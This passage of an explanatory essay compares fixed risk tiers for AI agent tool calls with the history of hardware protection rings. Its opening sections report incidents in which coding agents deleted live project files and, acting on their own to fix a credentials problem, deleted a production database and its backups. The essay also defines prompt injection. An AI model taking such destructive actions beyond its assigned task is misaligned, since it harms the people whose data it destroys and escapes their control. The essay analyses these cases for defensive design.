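# Fixed risk tiers for AI agent actions and the decline of multi-ring hardware protection

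## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by sending commands to other software. It may read files, edit code, query a database or send a message, and some of these actions can do irreversible damage. Many agent frameworks, the software developers use to build and run agents, therefore assign each kind of action to a risk tier in advance. Actions in the low-risk tiers run freely, while those in the high-risk tiers need a person's approval or an agent with a better record. Some frameworks call their tiers rings, after the protection rings in processor design, which are numbered levels of privilege for running programs. The Multics operating system had eight such levels, and most operating systems today have two.

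Deleting a directory shows how hard it can be to choose a risk tier for an action. Deleting a scratch folder of temporary files that a build script can recreate in a minute is routine cleanup, but deleting a directory in a production store, which holds a working business's live data, can be ruinous. The agent uses the same tool for both. If that tool has a low tier, the ruinous deletion runs without review, and if it has a high tier, the agent must ask permission each time it cleans up its own files. GitLab, whose platform hosts software projects, takes the second approach by default in *Agent tool governance*. It sorts agent tools into read, write and delete, lets read tools run without a prompt, and holds every write or delete until the user approves it.

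Requiring approval does not solve the problem. In September 2026 TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relayed a developer's complaint, from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it came upon Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other places on the disk. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted what it found. It also damaged the project's Git repository, the record of earlier versions, beyond recovery. Both reports rely on one developer's account. If it is right, an approval prompt might have done little good, because it would have described clearing a test environment,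 which the developer had asked the agent to do.

### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a host program that runs commands for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), describes how this works. The host gives the model a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The host executes the request and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next step. The review defines tool calls broadly enough to include any request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit, so both a weather lookup and a bank transfer count. One study it cites counted 177,436 agent tools that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing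 share of them could take actions as well as look things up.

*AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a program for intercepting tool calls, defines an action as a record with seven fields: a category (one of eleven, such as file read, file delete, shell command or network request), the tool's name, a plain-language description, the parameters, the raw text of the command, an optional session identifier, and the time. Deletions of two different directories have the same category and tool name but different parameters and raw text, so a tier based only on category or tool name cannot distinguish them.

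Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to a model. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, which presents the company's own remedy, points out that MCP has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs. Whoever runs the agent has to supply that check. What to check is also less obvious than in conventional software, which ties a permission to a logged-in user. Surapani and colleagues observe that with an agent, one party asks for the task, another may choose the action, a third may hold the credentials and a fourth receives the request.

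### Protection domains

The damage an agent can do depends first on what it can reach. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes rental-management software, along with the backups. It did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage. The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. When it ran into a credentials problem, it tried to fix it by itself. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it used an access token that was intended for a limited function but in practice gave broad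 powers over the Railway infrastructure.

A running program's protection domain is the set of things it may read, write, execute or call at a given moment. At PocketOS the task was in staging, but the domain that came with the token also included production and the backups.

The concept is much older than agents. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, started from the observation that a process, or running program, has different powers in different settings. His simplest example is a computer with a supervisor state and a user state. A program may operate the input and output devices, change the memory protection or halt the machine only in the supervisor state. Programmers now call this the kernel/user split, the kernel being the core of the operating system. Lampson also put domains in a table, the access matrix, with a row for each domain and a column for each object that needs protection. The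 entry A(i, j) lists what domain i may do to object j: read it, write it, own it, or nothing.

A domain can change while a program runs. Schroeder and Saltzer's *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, published a year after Lampson's work, gives an example in which user A lets user B access a sensitive file, but only through a program of A's that records each use. The file is outside the domain while B's own code runs, enters it when A's program takes over within the same process, and leaves it when control returns to B. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* allows for this change by defining a domain as the set of objects that a principal (whoever holds the authorizations) may "currently" access directly.

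Schroeder and Saltzer thought it was a hard research problem to support any number of domains, with any relation between them, while keeping the mechanism inexpensive and simple. Rings were the compromise, with domains strictly ordered so that whenever m is greater than n, the powers of ring m are a subset of those of ring n. Schroeder and Saltzer say this description came in hindsight. The designers of Multics had thought of rings as a natural extension of the supervisor and user states.

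### Fixed tiers and decisions made on request

A fixed risk tier is a danger label that someone attaches to an action in advance and that does not change with the circumstances of use. As a function it has one input, T(name). Dynamic authorization means deciding whether to allow an action when the agent requests it, and the decision has a second input, D(name, context). Context is whatever besides the action's name bears on its danger. (Lampson's paper has the word too, but there it is a synonym for domain.)

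When an agent is about to delete a directory, the context includes the arguments, above all the path, and the state of the target, such as whether a backup exists and whether the folder contains links to somewhere else. It also includes the task, since the user may have asked for a clean-up or only for a bug fix, and the agent's earlier actions, since deleting a directory loses nothing if a sound copy has already been made. Finally, it includes provenance, which is where a piece of data or an instruction came from and therefore how far it can be trusted. The order to delete may have come from the user, or from a sentence that a stranger planted in an email and the model mistook for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues note that an inbox is both something an agent needs permission to read and a possible source of hostile orders. *AIRGuard* (2026), a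 design for a guard that uses context, estimates the risk of a sensitive action partly from provenance and partly from whether the task requires the expected effect and whether that effect resembles a known attack.

Authorization is dynamic when the system makes the decision only once a request arrives, using the context of that request. This is easy to confuse with a system of fixed labels, which may also do its checking at the last moment. GitLab's software consults its rules just before a tool runs, but the rule depends on the user's role and the tool, and an administrator or a default setting chose it beforehand. A processor with rings checks even more often, at every memory reference, but it also uses numbers that someone set earlier. Schroeder and Saltzer made sure that a change in those numbers would take effect at once, though they expected that such changes would rarely be needed.

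Some schemes fall in between. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts tool calls into four tiers, R0 to R3, which are research annotations and not a security standard. The tier depends on both the tool and its arguments, so an unfiltered bulk delete can rank above a filtered one. A scheme like this could distinguish the scratch folder from the production store if their paths showed the difference. It would probably have missed the junctions, because the danger there came from the state of the disk.

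### What carries the label

In a ring system, each process has a current ring number, and each segment of memory has numbers that mark which rings may use it and how. The processor compares these numbers, so whether a write goes through depends on which code is writing and where, not on a risk level assigned to the write instruction itself.

Safety engineers also use fixed grades, called integrity levels (SIL in industrial plant, ASIL in road vehicles). They assign them to safety functions, such as a sensor, controller and valve that together shut a process down when the pressure climbs too high. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* explains that the level expresses a requirement on the probability that the function will perform satisfactorily. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, compares it to the weight of snow that a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands.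 In ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the level also determines which of the standard's requirements apply. A high integrity level therefore means that protective equipment must hardly ever fail, whereas a high risk tier on a tool call means that the call itself may do harm.

Agent frameworks label actions, and some also label agents. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification with four execution rings, derives a ring for each action from its declared properties and a ring for each agent from a trust score, then compares the two. The comparison leaves out the action's target, although separate rules limit how much of the file system each ring can access. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades whole agents. Its worked example rates a tool-using agent that a human supervises without approving each step as Tier 3 (high risk), mainly because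 such an agent can access many outside systems and leak data in many ways.

These differences limit what anyone can infer from one field about another. Multics and Microsoft's draft share a word, and both compare numbers, but Multics compares the running code's number with the target's, while the draft compares the agent's number with the action's. If the middle rings failed because programs do not sort neatly by trust, that would bear directly on trust scores for agents, but applying it to the danger of a deletion would take further argument. If they failed because of the design of particular processors, the failure might not bear on tool calls at all. Similarly, if fixed levels work well for a shut-off valve, that is evidence about a device with one job in one known place, not about a general-purpose delete tool.

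The schemes do share a strict order. The five risk levels in *AgentTrust*, from none to critical, are totally ordered, meaning that of any two different levels, one is always higher. Protection rings and integrity levels are totally ordered too. A defect in ordering itself would therefore affect all of these schemes, whatever their labels are attached to.

The first question is why most operating systems use only two privilege levels, even though many of them run on processors that offer more. The second is whether the reasons also apply to fixed risk tiers for agent actions, or only to ranking running code by privilege.

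## How protection rings worked in Multics

Multics was a time-sharing system, which let many people use one large computer at once from terminals. MIT, General Electric and Bell Telephone Laboratories began planning it in 1964 as the prototype of a "computer utility", which would supply computing much as a power company supplies electricity. *Multics*, a 1972 review of the project by Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, reports some 500 registered users at MIT. The designers had to keep these users' work separate but also wanted to let them share programs and data easily.

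Rings were meant to solve a problem created by sharing. Multics placed the procedures of its supervisor, or kernel, inside the memory of every user's process, where the user's programs could call them like ordinary subroutines. *Overview of the Multics Protection Mechanism* (Graham and Padlipsky, 1967) explained that permissions attached to a user's name could not protect these procedures. When file-system code runs inside user B's process, it runs on B's behalf. B needs files, so B must have access to that code, but granting it would also let B's own programs call routines that only other parts of the supervisor should call. The system therefore had to distinguish between two pieces of code running for the same person.

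### Three ring numbers for each segment

Multics memory consists of segments, each a numbered array of words that holds a program or data. To find a word, the processor looks up the segment's descriptor, a table entry that gives the segment's location and access rules. Each process has its own table of descriptors, so one user may be able to write to a segment that another can only read. Schroeder and Saltzer stored the access rules in the descriptor because the processor already has to consult it at every memory reference, so the hardware can check the rules with little extra work.

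Three flags in the descriptor show whether the process may read, write or execute the segment at all. The supervisor sets them from the segment's access control list, which names the users who may use it. Ring numbers then limit each permission to certain rings. A register in the processor holds the current ring, from 0 (most privileged) to 7 (least). The rings' powers are nested, so one number is enough to define each permission. If the descriptor records 4 for writing, code in rings 0 to 4 may write the segment. Schroeder and Saltzer call this range of rings a bracket.

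Each descriptor has three ring numbers, with R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, and they define four ranges:

- The write bracket is rings 0 to R1.
- The read bracket is rings 0 to R2.
- The execute bracket is rings R1 to R2.
- The gate extension is rings R2 + 1 to R3.

Code in the gate extension can only call the segment at a gate, one of its fixed entry points. It cannot read the segment or start executing it anywhere else. The gates occupy the first words of the segment, so the descriptor only has to record how many there are.

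The execute bracket has a lower limit, although nesting alone would let ring 0 run anything. The designers added the limit to prevent a process in a privileged ring from accidentally jumping into a program meant for a less privileged one and running it with too much power. R1 is both the top of the write bracket and the bottom of the execute bracket, so at most one ring can both write and execute a given segment. Without this restriction, a less privileged ring could influence a more privileged one by rewriting the code it runs, according to Van Vleck's *Glossary of Multics acronyms and terms*. In the glossary's example, the standard system command ls has ring numbers 1, 5 and 5, so rings 1 to 5 can run it but only rings 0 and 1 can change it. A user's own program has 4, 4 and 4, and runs only in ring 4.

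### Calling through a gate

The glossary also lists a real supervisor segment, hcs_, with the ring numbers 0, 0 and 5. Only ring 0 may read, write or execute it freely, while rings 1 to 5 may call its gates. Suppose a segment with these numbers has three gates, at words 0, 1 and 2.

A program in ring 4 issues the CALL instruction with word 2 as its target. The processor fetches the descriptor, confirms that the execute flag is on and makes three comparisons. (Strictly, they use the effective ring, explained below, which here is also 4.)

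1. The target must be a gate, and 2 is less than the gate count of 3.
2. The caller's ring must not be below the execute bracket, and 4 ≥ R1 = 0.
3. The caller's ring must not be above the gate extension, and 4 ≤ R3 = 5.

The new ring is the smaller of the caller's ring and R2, which is min(4, 0) = 0. The processor sets the current ring to 0 and continues at word 2. Since the ring and the instruction address change together, the calling program cannot run arbitrary instructions in ring 0.

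If the program calls word 7 instead, perhaps to skip the instructions at the gate that check its request, the first comparison fails because 7 is not less than 3. The processor then traps, which means it interrupts the program and starts the supervisor at a fixed location in ring 0 instead of running the code at word 7.

A program in ring 6 that calls word 2 passes the first comparison, because word 2 is a gate, and it passes the second. It fails the third because 6 is greater than 5, so the processor traps again.

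Gates could also differ from user to user, because the ring numbers and the gate list came from the access control list. Schroeder and Saltzer mention a gate for registering new users that was open only to system administrators' processes. Rings thus supplemented permissions based on identity.

A privileged procedure needs working memory that its caller cannot tamper with, so each ring of a process has its own stack, the segment where procedures keep temporary data. When a call changes rings, the processor finds the new stack from the new ring number, without relying on anything the caller supplies.

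Returning from the supervisor to the user's program needs no gate, because the RETURN instruction raises the ring number, which only takes powers away. But RETURN must not leave the program in too low a ring. If a caller in ring 4 could make its ring number appear to be 0, the supervisor would return control to it with full privilege. To prevent this, each register that holds an address also holds a ring number, which the processor never lets fall below the current ring. While the program runs in ring 4, these numbers are therefore all 4 or higher. RETURN takes its new ring from the address it follows, so a return through one of the caller's registers leads to ring 4 or higher.

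Calls from a more privileged procedure to a less privileged one were harder to support than the reverse. The called procedure may lack access to its arguments, and because the return increases privilege, it needs a temporary gate that must disappear after use. Schroeder and Saltzer found no straightforward way to handle this in the processor, so the calls trap to supervisor software.

### Checking arguments with the caller's rights

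A gate controls where a caller enters the supervisor, but the caller also supplies arguments, which can be dangerous. Suppose a program in ring 4 asks the supervisor to copy a line of typed input into a buffer, and gives the address of one of the supervisor's own tables as the buffer. The program cannot write to that table, but the supervisor can, so it would damage its own data if it carried out the request as given.

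In the early software version of rings, a supervisor routine checked arguments one call at a time. According to Graham and Padlipsky, the protection software generally had to copy the data into a secure segment first, because another process sharing the memory could change the data between when it was checked and when it was used.

Schroeder and Saltzer moved the address check into the processor. Each time a program reads or writes memory, the processor compares the segment's brackets with an effective ring, which may be higher than the current one. Where an instruction finds its target through an indirect word (a word in memory that holds another address), the calculation is:

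effective ring = max(current ring, ring number in the address register, ring number in the indirect word, R1 of the segment containing the indirect word)

In the buffer example, the caller puts the list of argument addresses in its own stack segment, where R1 is 4, and leaves the list's location in a register whose ring number is 4. The supervisor, running in ring 0, looks up the buffer's address in that list. Even if the caller has written a false ring number of 0 into the list, the effective ring is max(0, 4, 0, 4) = 4, so the supervisor has only its caller's rights for this reference. The table's write bracket contains only ring 0, so the write fails. If the caller had given the address of a buffer it was allowed to write to, the write would have succeeded.

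The last term in the formula accounts for possible tampering. R1 is the highest ring that can write to a segment, so it marks the least privileged code that could have changed the address stored there. The processor has no record of which code actually wrote the address, so it assumes the least privileged writer possible. When one procedure passes an argument on to another in a more privileged ring, the argument keeps the higher ring number.

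This protection has two gaps. A privileged procedure can discard it by deliberately lowering the ring number stored with an address. More importantly, the hardware checks where an argument is stored, not whether its value makes sense. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, listed this among the system's weaknesses. Every supervisor entry point had to test the values itself, and a reviewer would have had to trace hundreds of lines of code to confirm that some of them did. A program allowed to call a gate that deletes segments would pass the same ring checks whichever segment it named. The access control lists might still stop the deletion based on who requested it, but they don't assess whether it is wise.

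### What the eight rings were for

The choice of eight rings had no theoretical basis. Graham and Padlipsky's 1967 manual describes 64 rings, with the lower half for the system and the upper half for users, but assigns definite roles to only a few. Schroeder and Saltzer say that another system might need more or fewer than eight and call the number of supervisor layers "an interesting engineering design problem". The table compares their plan with the later uses Van Vleck records.

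| Ring | Plan in 1972 | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Core of the supervisor, including access control and the sharing of memory and processors | Supervisor |
| 1 | Rest of the supervisor, including accounting and file searches | Message handling, secure networking |
| 2 | Protected subsystems written by users | Reserved for shared parts of the system |
| 3 | Protected subsystems written by users | Mail, database manager, a bulletin board, subsystems supplied by individual sites |
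| 4 | Ordinary user programs | Ordinary user programs |
| 5 | Untested or borrowed programs | Restricted ring for subsystems that users developed |
| 6 and 7 | Isolated programs with no access to supervisor gates | Very restricted subsystems |

The Multics designers split the supervisor between rings 0 and 1 to limit the spread of errors. Programmers could change the accounting code in ring 1, for example, without recertifying the procedures in ring 0.

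Rings 2 and 3, intended for protected subsystems, were the more novel part of the plan. A protected subsystem is a set of programs and data that other code can enter only through gates. Schroeder and Saltzer's examples are a proprietary compiler and a program that answers questions about a sensitive database and logs each request. On a system with only a kernel/user split, such a program would have to go into the kernel to be protected from its users, and the kernel's maintainers would first have to audit it. With rings, a user could offer such a program without involving the maintainers.

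The higher rings let users protect themselves from the programs they ran. A user could debug a program in ring 5, giving it access only to the segments it was supposed to use. Many of its addressing errors would then cause a trap instead of damaging other files. A teacher's grading program could run in ring 4 and run students' programs in ring 6. The students' programs could not call the supervisor, but they could call any gates the grading program provided.

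Software prevented any program running in ring n from giving a segment a ring number below n. Without this rule, a user could have labeled a program for ring 0.

### Why the designers accepted a strict order

Protection between rings works in only one direction. Suppose a computation needs a proprietary compiler from one company and a confidential database program from another, and neither company trusts the other. If the compiler is in ring 2 and the database program in ring 3, the compiler can read and alter whatever the database program can. Swapping them exposes the compiler to the database program instead. If both are in ring 3, neither is protected from the other, because code in the same ring of a process has the same powers.

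This is the problem of mutual suspicion, and Schroeder and Saltzer state that rings do not solve it for programs within a single process. They also acknowledge that each ring of a process can protect only one subsystem at a time. Different processes may use ring 3 for different subsystems, but a process that needs three user-written subsystems at once has only rings 2 and 3 to put them in.

One of their two reasons for accepting these limits was that people can understand a strict order. With such an order, a designer can work out whether the protection is complete, and Schroeder and Saltzer thought that complicated access control was often insecure.

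Nesting also reduced the overhead of calls between rings. In a call to a more privileged ring, it guaranteed that the called procedure could reach every argument its caller could legitimately pass, and that the return needed no gate. The processor could therefore handle both the call and the return with a few comparisons of small numbers. Calls to a less privileged ring had neither guarantee, so they needed software. Domains with no fixed order would have raised the same difficulties for calls in general.

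The designers thought protection could eventually move beyond strictly ordered rings. Corbató and colleagues described the work on rings as a step towards a less constrained organisation, and Saltzer noted that Schroeder's 1972 doctoral thesis had already set out a more general scheme, though no one had yet implemented it in Multics.

### How much Multics used its rings

Multics first ran on the 645, a General Electric computer with no ring hardware. Green (1993), in *Multics Virtual Memory*, recalls that software enforced the rings instead. Each process had a separate table of descriptors for every ring it used. Trying to cross from one ring to another caused a fault, which interrupted the program so that the supervisor could switch tables. The routine in charge, called the Gatekeeper in Graham and Padlipsky's manual, checked that each crossing was legal and recorded where the call had to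 return. For calls to less privileged rings, it also had the arguments copied into memory that the called procedure could reach.

Robert Graham, who had worked out the initial ring design, proposed hardware for it in 1967 and published the idea in 1968. His plan already had the three ring numbers in each descriptor and a register for the current ring, so the processor could check ordinary references by itself, but software still had to handle every crossing. The Hitac 5020, a Japanese system, implemented something similar, but Multics never adopted Graham's version. Schroeder's 1969 master's thesis proposed automating calls into privileged rings and the returns from them.

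At first, programmers made little use of the rings. Schroeder and Saltzer report that Multics began with two supervisor rings and one user ring. The developers then temporarily merged the two supervisor rings while they improved the software for crossing between rings, which left a system designed for many rings with only a kernel/user split. When Schroeder and Saltzer wrote their paper, the use of more than two rings in one computation was still "just beginning to be exploited".

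Because crossing between rings was slow, programmers also gave full privileges to more code. The package that controlled typewriter terminals needed protection only for copying data through shared buffers and issuing the privileged instruction that started a transfer. But these two functions were entangled with the rest of the package, which did things like convert character codes, and the programmers put all of it in the most privileged ring. Schroeder and Saltzer saw the same pattern in the file systems of many computers, whose designers ran entire file searches inside the supervisor to avoid calling it repeatedly.

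They expected hardware support to change this. Once calling into a privileged ring was no more complex than any other call, programmers would have less reason to bundle functions together and would use the middle rings significantly more. Some evidence suggested this could work. Corbató and colleagues describe an experiment in which the developers moved several supervisor procedures that needed protection, but not full privilege, into an intermediate ring. They judged it a success and concluded that layering was a practical way to reduce the amount of fully privileged code.

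On the new computer, the Honeywell 6180, calling a protected subsystem took no more execution time than calling an ordinary subroutine, as the designers had hoped, according to Saltzer's account of the system in the summer of 1973. Yet about 300 of the system's 2,000 program modules, or 15 percent, were still in the most protected area, where an error in any of them could compromise security. Saltzer attributed the excess partly to design decisions made when crossing between rings was slow. Programmers had also taken shortcuts in the rush to get the system running, and had sometimes protected a whole subsystem because no one had worked out which parts needed it. Faster hardware could remove only the first of these causes. Because the code was older than the new processor, these figures are weak evidence of what programmers would do once they were used to it. Saltzer thought that restructuring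 might shrink the protected area to as little as a tenth of its size.

The table shows that the people who built Multics later used rings 1 and 3. Ordinary users apparently did this much less. Saunders (2002), in *Using Ring 5*, recalls learning at a users' meeting in 1984 that he was the only known user with ring gates of his own design. He was recalling, 18 years later, what colleagues had told him, and they may not have known about every site. But by 1984 ring hardware had been in service for about a decade, so the overhead of crossing rings could no longer explain why so few others had designed their own gates.

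Saunders had a different kind of problem in his own project. He worked for Honeywell and wanted to enforce version-management rules that programmers could not get around, so he confined the project's users to ring 5. The standard tools were all supposed to have ring numbers 1, 5 and 5, which would have let them work there. But the compiler gave every new segment the numbers 4, 4 and 4, and the local staff had left those numbers in place whenever they fixed and recompiled a tool. This made no difference in ring 4, where almost everyone worked, but it made the tools fail in ring 5. Saunders at first found about five such cases a day. After three months the rate had dropped to one a week, and he reports that the system then enforced his rules for four years without an error.

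## Why most operating systems settled on two levels

Two privilege levels were already common when the Multics designers chose more. Tangney (1980), in *History of Protection in Computer Systems*, traces them to computers of the early 1960s, which ran one user's program at a time and only had to protect the monitor, a small forerunner of the operating system. In his example, the monitor starts at memory location 40000. Instructions fetched from above that point may use any location, while those fetched from below it may use only the locations below. The exception is that they may jump to location 40000, where the monitor accepts requests.

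In 1964, when IBM introduced System/360, computers began to hold several users' programs in memory at once. Designers had to protect these programs from one another, the operating system from all of them, and shared files and devices from misuse. According to Tangney, they used memory protection to confine each program to its own area of memory, and a kernel/user split to protect the operating system and the devices.

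Separate memory areas keep users' programs apart, so no user's program has to rank above another's. The levels only have to distinguish the operating system from everything else, and two are enough for that. A third level needed another purpose, such as supporting the divided supervisor and user-written subsystems that the Multics designers had in mind.

### Programs that do not fit a ranking

Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that rings did not solve the problem of mutual suspicion, where two programs each need protection from the other. For example, two device drivers from different manufacturers might each be able to damage the other, and there is no reason to rank either one higher.

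Mutual suspicion does not fully explain why the middle rings stayed empty. Running two drivers in ring 1 would not protect them from each other, but it would still protect the kernel in ring 0 from both. That is better than running them in ring 0, as many operating systems do.

The parts of an operating system can be hard to rank too. In 1974, researchers at MIT began a project to simplify the Multics supervisor so that auditors could check it for security. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) describes six large modules that looked almost like a neat stack, each resting on the one below. Closer inspection revealed circular dependencies among them.

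One circular dependency began with page control, the module that fetches data from disk when a program refers to a page that is not in main memory. During the wait, page control called process control to give the processor to another program. Process control then had to load that program's saved state from a segment, so it called segment control, which relied on page control to bring the segment into memory.

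A ring boundary drawn through such a circle gives little protection. If the module in ring 0 works correctly only when the module in ring 1 does, an error in ring 1 can still make ring 0 fail. The researchers did find a design without circles. They split process control into a lower part, which managed a fixed number of virtual processors and kept their states permanently in main memory, and an upper part, which managed any number of user processes and could safely use virtual memory. Other circles arose from limits on disk space and from full disks, and some of the solutions required small additions to the processor. Working out the main design took two theses, and someone building an ordinary operating system had little reason to do that much work.

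Maurice Wilkes, who had headed the computer laboratory at Cambridge, criticized rings in *Operating systems in a changing world*, a December 1993 address published in 1994 and later reprinted in *The Evolution of the high-performance workstation*. He thought that a hierarchy did not closely match what system programmers needed, and that rings "gave little or no improvement" on having two modes. He granted that rings were easy to implement efficiently in hardware, but saw little else in their favor.

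Wilkes had worked on an alternative, the Cambridge CAP computer, which had no hierarchy of protection. Its designers wanted each module of a program to have access to exactly the data it needed. Yet in the same address Wilkes judged that fine-grained protection had also proved "a blind alley". This is evidence that the strict ordering of protection levels was not the sole cause. If it had been the main obstacle, machines without it should have done better in the market, and by Wilkes's account they did not.

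### The cost of crossing between levels

Schroeder and Saltzer put more emphasis on the overhead of calls between rings. This overhead had led programmers to put whole packages, such as the Multics typewriter software, in ring 0. It also discourages using middle rings, because each extra boundary can add crossings. A request that goes from a user's program to ring 1 and then to ring 0 crosses two boundaries on the way in and two on the way out.

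The Multics Kernel Design Project tested the effects of removing code from the programs that could compromise security. These programs initially had 54,000 lines, with 44,000 in ring 0 and most of the rest in the service that handled logins and accounting. Schroeder and colleagues estimated that their combined changes would remove 28,000 lines.

| Change | Lines removed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moving out the dynamic linker | 2,000 | Trial version |
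| Moving out part of the management of names | 1,000 | Trial version |
| Reducing the trusted part of the login and accounting service | 9,000 | Trial version |
| Moving out most of the network software | 6,000 | Estimate |
| Moving out part of system start-up | 2,000 | Estimate |
| Rewriting assembly language in PL/I | 8,000 | Estimate from experiments |

The saving in the last row came from rewriting assembly code in PL/I, a higher-level language that takes fewer lines for the same program. It made the kernel easier to read but did not reduce what the kernel did. The other changes cut 20,000 lines, or 37 percent of the original total.

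Moving code out of the kernel simplified both the kernel and the code that moved. The dynamic linker, which connects a running program to the routines it calls, made up only about 4 percent of the kernel's code, but removing it eliminated 11 percent of the entry points that users' programs could call. The code for managing names shrank to a quarter of its size after the move, because much of its complexity had come from being in the kernel.

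These changes had little effect on speed. The linker ran somewhat slower, for reasons the researchers thought they could fix, while the name-management code ran somewhat faster. The login service slowed by about 3 percent. A redesigned memory manager was also slower, partly because PL/I code took about twice as long to run as the assembly language it replaced. The researchers never finished the trial of their new process scheduler, so their claim that it would perform about as well as the old one was a guess. Still, on the evidence they had, designers had kept much more code in the kernel than performance required because they feared slow calls.

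The linker and most of the network software moved from the kernel to the user domain, where ordinary programs run, rather than to an intermediate ring. Schroeder and colleagues describe the linker as having performed a user function all along. Fast crossings between rings can therefore help shrink the kernel without creating much use for the middle rings, because code that does not need full privilege may not need any.

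The project also found a security reason for keeping file searches in the kernel. In Multics, a user's right to open a file depended only on that file's own access list, so the path to the file might pass through directories whose contents the user was not allowed to see. If the search ran outside the kernel, the user's program would have to look up each directory in turn, and the results could reveal which names existed. The old supervisor avoided this by doing the whole search itself and reporting only that it had found the file or that the user had no access.

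To move the search out of the kernel, Richard Bratt, one of the MIT researchers, devised a kernel routine that always returned an identifier for a directory the user could not see, even if the directory did not exist. The user learned whether access was allowed only at the end of the path, and a refusal did not show whether any of the intermediate names were real. The researchers called the interface bizarre. The kernel had been doing extra work to hide whether directories existed, and faster calls alone would not have changed that.

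Later systems confirmed that software caused much of the delay in switching between levels. In measurements from the 1990s, a trivial request to the kernel took 1,000 to 1,500 processor cycles on most machines, but switching into the kernel and back accounted for only about 100 of them. The L3 microkernel, a deliberately small operating system core, reduced the total to about 150. Most systems had settled on two levels long before then.

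### Operating systems that had to run on many processors

An operating system can use four privilege levels only on a processor that has four, and many processors had fewer. Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993, ran on Intel's x86 processors but also on MIPS and PowerPC processors, which had only two levels. Microsoft therefore used two levels on x86 as well, with the kernel in ring 0 and applications in ring 3.

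Microsoft used only the privilege levels that all the processors had in common because this was simpler. If it had also used the middle rings where they existed, a component that relied on ring 1 for protection would have been safe on some computers and exposed on others, and programmers would have had to design and test for both.

Unix followed the same pattern. It spread by being ported to different kinds of computers, and its versions generally assumed only a kernel mode and a user mode. The VAX, a line of computers from Digital Equipment Corporation, had four modes, from most to least privileged: kernel, executive, supervisor and user. Digital sold two operating systems for it. Hall and Robinson point out in *Virtualizing the VAX Architecture* that VMS used all four modes, while ULTRIX-32, Digital's version of Unix, used two.

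Portability explains why Windows adopted two levels better than it explains why Windows kept them. Microsoft stopped supporting MIPS and PowerPC computers in the 1990s, but Windows 7, released in 2009, still used two levels. By then programmers had written a huge number of drivers to run in ring 0, and moving them to a third level would have meant changing them.

### One bit in the x86 page table

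Another obstacle was memory protection on x86 processors, which have two mechanisms for it. Segmentation resembles the Multics scheme in that a segment can be almost any size and its descriptor includes a privilege level from 0 to 3. Paging divides memory into fixed-size pages, and each page's entry in the page table has only one privilege bit, which marks the page as supervisor or user.

Code in rings 1 and 2 cannot execute the most privileged instructions, which the processor reserves for ring 0. But paging has only two privilege levels, with rings 0, 1 and 2 as supervisor and ring 3 as user.

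Suppose a system puts a device driver in ring 1 to protect the kernel from it, and relies on paging alone to protect memory. If the driver tries to load a new page table, the processor blocks it because only ring 0 code may do so. But the kernel keeps a list of its routines' addresses in a supervisor page that both it and the driver can write to. The driver can replace one of those addresses with the address of its own code. The next time the kernel uses that address, it runs the driver's code in ring 0, where the code can load the new page table.

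Two levels have equivalent privilege when code at the less privileged level can obtain the powers of the other. Rings 0 and 1 are equivalent when paging is the only memory protection. Running a driver in ring 1 may still catch some mistakes, such as accidentally executing a privileged instruction, but it cannot contain a hostile driver.

Paging on x86 processors does not distinguish the middle rings from ring 0, but a system can use segments to keep ring 1 out of the kernel's memory. Most widely used systems, including Windows, Linux and macOS, rely mainly on paging because their designers wanted portability and other processors also have paging. In 64-bit mode, x86 processors also ignore the size limits of most segments, so segments offer less protection.

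Paging can support more than two privilege levels. The VAX had four modes, and each page table entry recorded the least privileged mode that could read the page and the least privileged mode that could write it. Since permission to write implied permission to read, there were only 15 possible combinations, which fit into four bits. Intel chose to distinguish only two levels in its page tables, although its segments already had four.

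### How the VAX lost a boundary without losing security

VMS is the best-known operating system with four modes, but not all of the boundaries between them protected against attack. This became clear in the 1980s, when engineers at Digital tried to run VMS inside a virtual machine. They were building a virtual-machine monitor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer as if each had its own. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that they wanted the monitor to earn an A1 rating, the highest that the US National Computer Security Center awarded.

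The virtual machine monitor had to be the only software running in kernel mode, because any operating system that ran there could have taken over the whole machine. That left three modes for VMS, which used four. The engineers solved this with ring compression, which kept user and supervisor modes as they were and ran both the virtual machine's executive and kernel modes in the real executive mode.

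Hall and Robinson describe how the engineers hid this from VMS. The engineers added a bit to the processor's status word to show that a virtual machine was running, and a register to hold the mode the virtual machine was supposed to be in. When VMS read the current mode, modified microcode (the processor's built-in low-level instructions) returned the value in this register. When VMS tried to change modes, the processor trapped to the monitor, which imitated the change. VMS therefore ran as if kernel and executive modes were separate, although the hardware used the same mode for both.

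The monitor could not hide the mode change as easily in memory. It translated each of the virtual machine's page tables into a shadow page table for the real processor to use. When VMS restricted a page to kernel mode, the shadow table had to open it to executive mode, because the virtual kernel now ran in that mode. As a result, the virtual machine's executive-mode code could also read and write the kernel's pages.

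Hall and Robinson considered three ways to restore the boundary:

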